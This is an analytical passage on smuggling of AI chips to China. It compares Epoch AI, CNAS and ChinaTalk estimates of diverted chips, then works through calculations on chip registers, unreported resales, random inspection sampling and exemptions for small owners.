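To estimate diversion, Epoch AI starts from the allegations in the table and discounts them. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then takes off about another fifth for inaccurate reports. A rough calculation using the middle of each range leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents.

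The next input is the detection rate, the share of all diverted computing power that investigators and reporters have found. Epoch AI's middle value is about 25 percent, so the rough calculation gives a true total of 600,000. A rate of 10 percent would give 1.5 million, and a rate of 80 percent would give fewer than 200,000. Epoch AI's full model, which repeatedly draws each uncertain number at random, gives a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate.

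There is no direct evidence for the 25 percent detection rate. Epoch AI drew on studies of other crimes, which suggest that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. It reasonably prefers these comparisons to drug smuggling, because company records can reveal years of earlier shipments once investigators catch a repeat offender. Epoch AI is unsure how high the rate could be. The study's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, and a note gives 10 to 60.

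The Earthmade charges are a small test of this assumption, because they came five months after the study and the company isn't in the table. At the price of the 27-server order, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or some 8,500 GPUs if each server held eight. That would make Earthmade the fourth-largest case on the list by number of chips. The alleged sales were in 2023 and 2024, so a fairly big case took about two years to become public. The undiscovered cases may therefore not all be small.

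Epoch AI estimates resales by multiplying the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, when fewer reporters were counting them. It assumes a vendor normally sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, but allows for much larger sales during a few months of 2025. It then adds about a fifth to cover chips that Chinese companies obtained without a vendor. The result is a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

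Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments supply specific quantities. Averaging makes the final interval, 290,000 to 1.6 million, narrower than either original interval. This narrowing would be fully justified only if the errors in the two estimates were unrelated. But both estimates rely partly on the same press investigations, and five of the twelve cases appear in the evidence for both, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the final interval.

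### The earlier estimates

The CNAS report by Grunewald and Fist gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that work to 2025. The figures below are from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | H100-equivalents in 2024 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
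| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | No figure |
| ChinaTalk | Builds on CNAS | Builds on CNAS | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Through 2025, Epoch AI's estimate is about 23 percent higher than the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures combined in number of chips, and 47 percent higher in computing power, measured in H100-equivalents. Most of that difference comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes fewer A100s in 2024 and many more B200s and B300s in 2025. The Supermicro indictment and press reports from China both support the assumption about 2025.

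The agreement between the three estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI modelled the resale half of its study on CNAS's method. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates would contain the same error.

In the CNAS model, Grunewald and Fist considered two smuggling routes the most likely at large scale. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in other countries and send them on. In the other, a working cloud company orders large lots directly from a chipmaker or server maker and passes on some of the chips. Neither route needs an individual seller, though a shell company could buy second-hand chips from anyone who had them. The model cannot show that such purchases are rare, because the choice of routes was an assumption.

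### Whether the small sellers are missing from the count

The table lists only cases that somebody found, and large cases are easier to find, so the 90 percent figure does not show that private sales of AI chips barely matter. An order of 2,400 H100s arranged by the broker called William was so big that Nvidia required an inspection of the site. Nobody would require an inspection because of the size of a single-server sale. The table would also omit an honest owner who sold a server to a stranger who then smuggled it, because the owner would have committed no crime and prosecutors would have no reason to describe the sale.

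Suppose that the larger cases in the table are complete but that, because of this bias, investigators have found only one in ten of the chips from cases of fewer than 2,000. The small cases would then amount to 35,000 H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of the total. If investigators had found only one in a hundred, the small cases would make up more than half. So every figure in the table could be correct and small-scale smuggling could still account for most of the diverted chips, if investigators miss nearly all of it.

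A small case is not necessarily a private sale, however. Hao Global, ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor make up more than 99 percent of the small group, and all three were companies accused of exporting chips as a business. The two people charged over ALX Solutions allegedly exported chips worth tens of millions of dollars, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. The merchant and the student had 66 chips between them. Even if only one in a hundred such sellers had been discovered, the chips from all of them would come to about 2,100 H100-equivalents, less than 1 percent of the total.

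The better evidence for small sellers comes from inside China. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported finding more than 70 distributors of banned chips on online marketplaces, and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, and spoke to 11. According to Epoch AI, many of the sellers the Journal found had dozens of chips each month. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

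Most of these vendors are missing from the table of cases because the reporters gave no total for them. If 100 vendors each sold 50 chips a month, they would sell 60,000 a year, about a third of Epoch AI's estimate for 2024. But 50 a month is only a guess at what "dozens" means, and some vendors may have advertised chips they did not have. The same may be true of the 132 listings that Grunewald and Fist found.

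But a vendor who sells dozens of chips may have bought them from someone who diverts thousands. Epoch AI warns that the same chips can appear in both halves of its evidence. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of banned chips were sold in China between April and July 2025, and repeatedly named Supermicro's servers as popular there. Some of those servers may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. Most of the Chinese sellers whom reporters interviewed said they worked with several distributors and with companies based overseas, according to CNAS. The vendor counts therefore show how chips reach their users in China, much as prisoners' answers show how a gun reached its last holder. They do not show who diverted the chips from lawful trade.

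Retail sales may be concentrated too. One vendor, Gate of the Era, made almost $400 million of the roughly $1 billion in sales that the Financial Times reported.

A US reporting rule would have little effect on these vendors, because selling the chips inside China breaks no Chinese law. It could matter only for their suppliers outside China. Some of those suppliers may well be buying used chips one server at a time, like the smuggler who drove around the western United States with a testing rig in his car. No one has estimated how many chips leave that way.

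### Closer to a straw purchase than to a private sale

Prosecutors have used a term from gun trafficking to describe chip smuggling. In a case from the same investigation as Hao Global, they charged Tom Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. The criminal complaint alleges that his co-conspirators obtained Nvidia GPUs through "straw purchasers and intermediaries", who said that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries to which exports need no licence.

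According to Fortune (2025), the defendants in the Janford case allegedly found customers in China before ordering the chips through the front company. As in a straw purchase of a gun, the hidden buyer was there from the start. In the Supermicro case, the manufacturer had a named customer, a purchase order and records of the intended use, none of which an exempt private sale would have left.

Not all of the people who sold chips to the false buyers were innocent, whereas a gun dealer who sells to a straw purchaser is normally deceived. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang helped deceive their own employer, and that the owner of Bitworks knew where his chips were going. Some gun traffickers similarly get their guns from corrupt licensed dealers.

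Checks on buyers do stop some of these purchases. In another case from 2026, prosecutors charged three men with trying to obtain chips for China through a company in Thailand. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, in the Thai company's name. According to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said the buyers had failed its checks and received no GPUs from it. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and its statement covers only its sales, not those of server makers and resellers.

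The handover from the false buyer to the real one is still an unreported transfer, and in the broad sense a private one. A rule that covered every holder would have required the Southeast Asian company to report it. The company would almost certainly not have reported an illegal sale to China, but to hide the sale it would have had to keep telling the authority that it still had $2.5 billion of servers, and each false statement could be a separate offence. An inspector could also have compared the company's claimed stock with what was in its buildings, which is the comparison that raised the questions about Megaspeed.

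Inspections can also fail. Prosecutors allege that Sun and others tried to mislead the manufacturer's auditors and Commerce Department inspectors about where the servers were. An authority would therefore need stronger proof than a count of machines in a warehouse, such as serial numbers that software reads from running chips.

Some reported transfers are closer to ordinary private resales. In November 2026 CBS News investigated Chinese-owned companies in the United States that had acquired advanced Nvidia chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that some of these companies later leased or sold the chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. Such a resale need not involve false paperwork. If the buyer was eligible and the shipment needed no licence, the resale may have been lawful, and no authority would have been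 told if the chips later moved again within the same country. Requiring owners to report resales could give officials information they now lack about such cases. But these owners are companies trading advanced chips across borders, so this gap has little to do with individuals who sell a single server.

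## What calculations show about when small unreported sales would add up

One unrecorded pistol is enough to kill someone, but training a large AI system takes hundreds or thousands of chips, far more than a single server holds. Small unreported chip sales therefore matter only if they add up. One buyer could gather enough chips for a large cluster, or the sales could leave so many errors in a register that officials could no longer pick out a serious diversion. The simple calculations below show when either might happen, using illustrative inputs except where a source is named.

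The number of chips a buyer needs depends on what the buyer wants to do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They calculate that 1,000 H100s would reach that limit in 12 days, 100 in about four months, 16 in two years and one in 32 years.

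### How many transfers go missing

Let s be the share of all transfers that are private, and c the share of private transfers that sellers report. If distributors report all their sales, the unreported share of all transfers is s(1 − c).

If 40 percent of chip transfers are private and private sellers report 35 percent of them, then 26 percent of all transfers go unreported (0.4 × 0.65). The 40 percent is near the top of the range for guns that bypass dealers, and the 35 percent is a guess informed by the weak response to some state gun laws. If the law exempted private sales, none would be reported, and the unreported share would rise to 40 percent. But if only 5 percent of transfers were private, the register would include 95 percent of transfers even if no private seller reported.

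The formula counts a false report as a report, so naming the wrong end user doesn't lower the score. It also gives every transfer equal weight, regardless of how many chips are sold. Suppose distributors make 600 sales a year averaging 800 chips each, and private sellers make 400 sales of eight chips each. The 260 unreported private sales then contain 2,080 chips, or 0.4 percent of all the chips sold. If just one of those 260 were a sale of 10,000 chips, it would contain almost five times as many chips as the other 259 combined.

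### What the register gets right after three resales

Let q be the chance that a given transfer is reported. If 26 percent of transfers go unreported, q is 0.74. The register shows the right current holder with probability q, because that depends only on whether the latest transfer was reported. It shows the complete chain of owners only if every transfer was reported, which has probability q^k over k resales. For three resales, that is 0.74^3, or about 0.41.

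After a chip's third resale, the register has its full history in 41 percent of cases. In another 33 percent, it lists the right holder but is missing at least one earlier sale. The authority would have noticed that gap when a seller who was not the listed holder filed a later report, and could have asked where the chip came from. In the remaining 26 percent, the register lists the wrong holder, and nothing reveals the error until the next report or an inspection.

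Missing reports hurt investigations more than inspections. An investigator who finds a chip in Shenzhen needs its full chain of holders to learn who let it go, whereas an inspector only needs to know who has a chip now.

Both figures apply only to resold chips, and most chips probably stay with their first owner. If first owners kept 90 percent of chips and the other 10 percent were each resold once, the register would list the right holder for 97.4 percent of all chips.

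The calculation also assumes that each seller decides whether to report independently of the previous seller. In practice, a chip sold once through an informal forum is likely to be sold that way again. If 26 percent of chips circulated only among people who never report, and everyone else always reported, the chance of a complete chain would be 74 percent instead of 41 percent. But the authority would completely lose track of the other 26 percent, because no later report would reveal the gap.

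### A thousand chips in lots of eight

Suppose a buyer wants to buy 1,000 chips without appearing on the register, and sellers are so careless that each purchase has only a 5 percent chance of being reported.

| Lot size | Purchases needed | Chance that nobody reports any of them |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chips | 2 | 90% |
| 50 chips | 20 | 36% |
| 8 chips | 125 | 0.2% |
| 1 chip | 1,000 | Practically zero |

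If the buyer splits the order into lots of eight, the chance that no seller reports a sale is 0.95 to the power of 125, or about 0.2%. Each of the 125 purchases could be from an honest seller, so even a rule that few sellers follow would very likely pick up some trace of the buyer.

The authority would have to add up the reports to get from a trace to a discovery, because a report that someone bought a single server is no cause for alarm. On average it would receive about six reports, covering some 50 of the 1,000 chips. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, a limit that a buyer of eight-GPU H100 servers exceeds with the third server. The authority would have about a 95 percent chance of receiving at least three of the 125 reports.

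That result depends heavily on each lot being reported or not independently of the others. Suppose the buyer instead gets all 125 lots from five sellers, each of whom either always reports or never does. If 5 percent of sellers always report, the average reporting rate is unchanged, but the chance that nobody reports rises from 0.2 percent to 77 percent. With a single broker supplying everything, it is 95 percent. The register's protection depends on how many people separately decide whether to report, and a buyer who finds a few sellers who never report escapes it entirely.

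Using many names also defeats it. If the buyer sets up 125 companies, the authority still gets about six reports, but each shows a different company with one server, so someone would have to connect the companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that exporters use software to search corporate filings for hidden links between a customer and entities of concern, such as companies under US trade restrictions. This is meant for checks before a sale, but an authority could run a similar search on its register to find companies with a common owner.

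The size of the used market limits the buyer too. If private sellers made 200 eight-chip sales a year, the buyer would need well over half of them, and other traders would notice. If they made 20,000 such sales, the buyer would need fewer than 1 in 100. Nobody has counted these sales, so it isn't clear which figure is closer.

The register would become less likely to detect such a buyer as AI training requires fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If 1,000 chips are enough today, about 333 would be enough in a year and 111 in two. The buyer would then need 42 purchases in a year and 14 in two. At the same 5 percent reporting rate, the chance that nobody reports any of them would rise from 0.2 percent today to 12 percent and then 49 percent. A rule that works now despite careless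 small sellers may therefore no longer work in 2028.

### Checking chips instead of sales

Rather than wait for reports, an authority can pick chips from the register at random and ask the listed holders to produce them. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that such audits need not cover every chip or seller, because a data centre able to train the most advanced systems needs so many chips that a sample would very probably include some of them.

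*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Fist and Grunewald, CNAS working paper, 2023) gives a formula for the number of checks needed to find at least one missing chip with confidence p, if N chips are missing from a stock of S: ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S). If 10,000 chips are missing from a million, 90 percent confidence takes 229 checks. Reaching that confidence in every six-month period would take about 460 checks a year, or roughly one chip in 2,000.

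The stock has grown since then. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Putting that number into the formula gives:

| Missing chips | Checks for 90 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 140,000 | About 330 |
| 10,000 | About 4,650 |
| 1,000 | About 46,500 |

The first row uses the median estimate of how many chips smugglers moved to China in 2024. A few hundred honest checks against a complete register would probably have found at least one of them. Finding a loss of 1,000 chips takes about 140 times as many checks, and repeating them every half-year doubles the number to about 93,000 a year. The programme that CNAS proposed could make about a third as many, 30,000 a year, at an estimated cost of $10 million to $12 million. Sampling can therefore find large diversions at low cost, but it becomes expensive for diversions about the size of our patient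 buyer's cluster.

Satellites don't fill the gap. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, they reliably detect only sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) analyzes a more demanding version, in which chips would log their activity and inspectors would check the logs for signs of a forbidden training run. A larger run leaves evidence on more chips, so inspectors need to check fewer of them. With 10 million chips in the world, inspectors would need about 77,000 checks a year to catch a run of about 10^25 operations, and about 6,000 to catch one 13 times larger. These figures also assume 90 percent confidence.

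Shavit also considers owners who each lend a small part of their chips to a joint project. Inspectors who audit one owner alone may well pick only chips that aren't part of the project, so the remedy is to sample everyone's chips as one pool. The same method applies to the buyer with 125 companies. In a random draw of 4,650 chips from 20.2 million, the chance of picking at least one of the buyer's 1,000 is about 21 percent, however many names the buyer uses. That is not high, but it doesn't depend on any seller's honesty.

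Drawing chips at random also sends most requests to big holders, without anyone having to target them. An owner of eight chips has about a 1 in 540 chance of receiving a request, while an owner of 10,000 has a 90 percent chance in the same draw.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving holders 24 to 48 hours to send the chosen chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, which is meant to be too little time to fetch a chip from another country. They consider the burden small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. In one fleet of 1,056 A100s and H100s, technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year, a much lower rate than the failure counts from Meta's training cluster would imply. Losing a GPU for a week would be more disruptive for a university whose only server has eight, and CNAS suggests keeping spare chips to lend.

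A holder could send a fake, or put the right serial number on the wrong chip. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number labels. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want staff who can recognise a swapped label, and suggest that inspectors test whether a chip works. They have less confidence in tracing a sample of chips through invoices and shipping papers, because holders can forge those and because a few large distributors supply a scattered network of small resellers, many of them abroad.

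### Honest sales that look like smuggling

A random draw can select only chips that are on the register, so the initial register has to be nearly complete. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says a census of existing chips should achieve very high coverage fairly easily, because a few companies hold most of them. Public research has been less complete so far. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner. Governments could do better with chipmakers' sales records, but those records show the first buyer and would have to be corrected for every later resale.

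Shavit proposes keeping the list current by recording resales and losses, and testing it with the same random checks. If a listed owner can't produce a chip, someone may have sold it secretly. These checks would give an authority a direct measure of how many transfers go unreported, which nobody has for guns. If 2.6 percent of entries named the wrong holder, as in the example above, a random sample of 4,650 would measure that share to within about half a percentage point.

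The published formulas count every missing chip as smuggled, but some would be missing because honest owners sold them without reporting it. If 2.6 percent of entries were wrong for this reason, about 121 of the 4,650 checks in the same sample would fail. A diversion of 10,000 chips would add two or three more failures. Even if unreported honest sales affected only 0.1 percent of chips, they would cause about five failures, roughly twice as many as the diversion.

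This seems to me the most likely way for small private sales to do damage. The chips may be harmlessly scattered among laboratories and start-ups, but officials have to investigate each failed check to find out whether the chip was diverted. Most cases should be easy to clear up, because the seller can name the buyer and the buyer can send in the chip. Cases are harder when the seller kept no invoice or the chip has since changed hands twice more.

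### Exempting small lots

Most writers on chip registers would exempt small owners from some requirements. CNAS suggests exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips from inspections as long as such purchases remain a small part of the market. Shavit would exempt individual buyers on the same condition. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites, provided they don't network the chips, combine them into something larger or move them to avoid monitoring.

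This is reasonable because few hobbyists or small laboratories own more than that, and Scher and colleagues expect clusters of under 100 chips to be quite difficult to find anyway. Their draft is less clear about sales. One clause requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, which, read literally, includes the sale of a single card. But in their commentary, they write that the draft does not require every sale to be registered, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once governments have listed the clusters.

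Even if exempt chips remain a small share of the total, there could be enough of them to be dangerous. One percent of CNAS's million chips was 10,000, the loss that its inspections were designed to detect. One percent of today's 20.2 million is 202,000, enough for two hundred clusters of 1,000. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their proportion. An exemption should therefore cap the number of exempt chips, and officials should review the cap as the computing needed for a dangerous system falls.

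For a buyer who splits an order, it also matters whether the law exempts small purchases or small holdings. If purchases of eight chips are exempt from reporting, all 125 of the buyer's purchases are lawful and unseen, and the 5 percent chance of a report drops to zero. If holdings of up to 16 chips are exempt, the buyer breaks the law with the third server, but only the buyer knows this because each seller sees just one sale.

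A ban on splitting orders helps a little. CNAS notes that US export rules already forbid exporters from splitting orders to stay within the limit for low-value shipments, though a smuggler could ignore this when buying. If 125 unconnected sellers each sell one server, none of them violates such a ban, because none has split an order.

The risk remains when the chips are in separate buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several small or medium-sized sites could train a system together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that developers could get around the 16-chip limit by spreading training across sites, at extra hardware cost, and recommends a chip registry combined with a limit on memory.

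*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes dealing with the problem earlier, by limiting small buyers' direct purchases and encouraging them to rent computing power instead. The chips would then stay in a few large data centres. This would work better than trying to track resales, but it would make universities and small companies dependent on cloud providers and would not address the chips they already own.

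A milder compromise is to exempt small owners from inspections and monitoring but still require them to report sales. Little would be lost by not inspecting them, since a random draw would rarely reach them. Exempting their sales as well would remove the 125 chances to notice a patient buyer and fill the register with errors that look like smuggling. If even a short notice is too much to ask of someone selling one old card, the law could require the seller to keep the serial number and the buyer's name for a few years. An official who drew one of those chips at random could then find out where it went, although these records would not reveal a buyer who was gathering chips.
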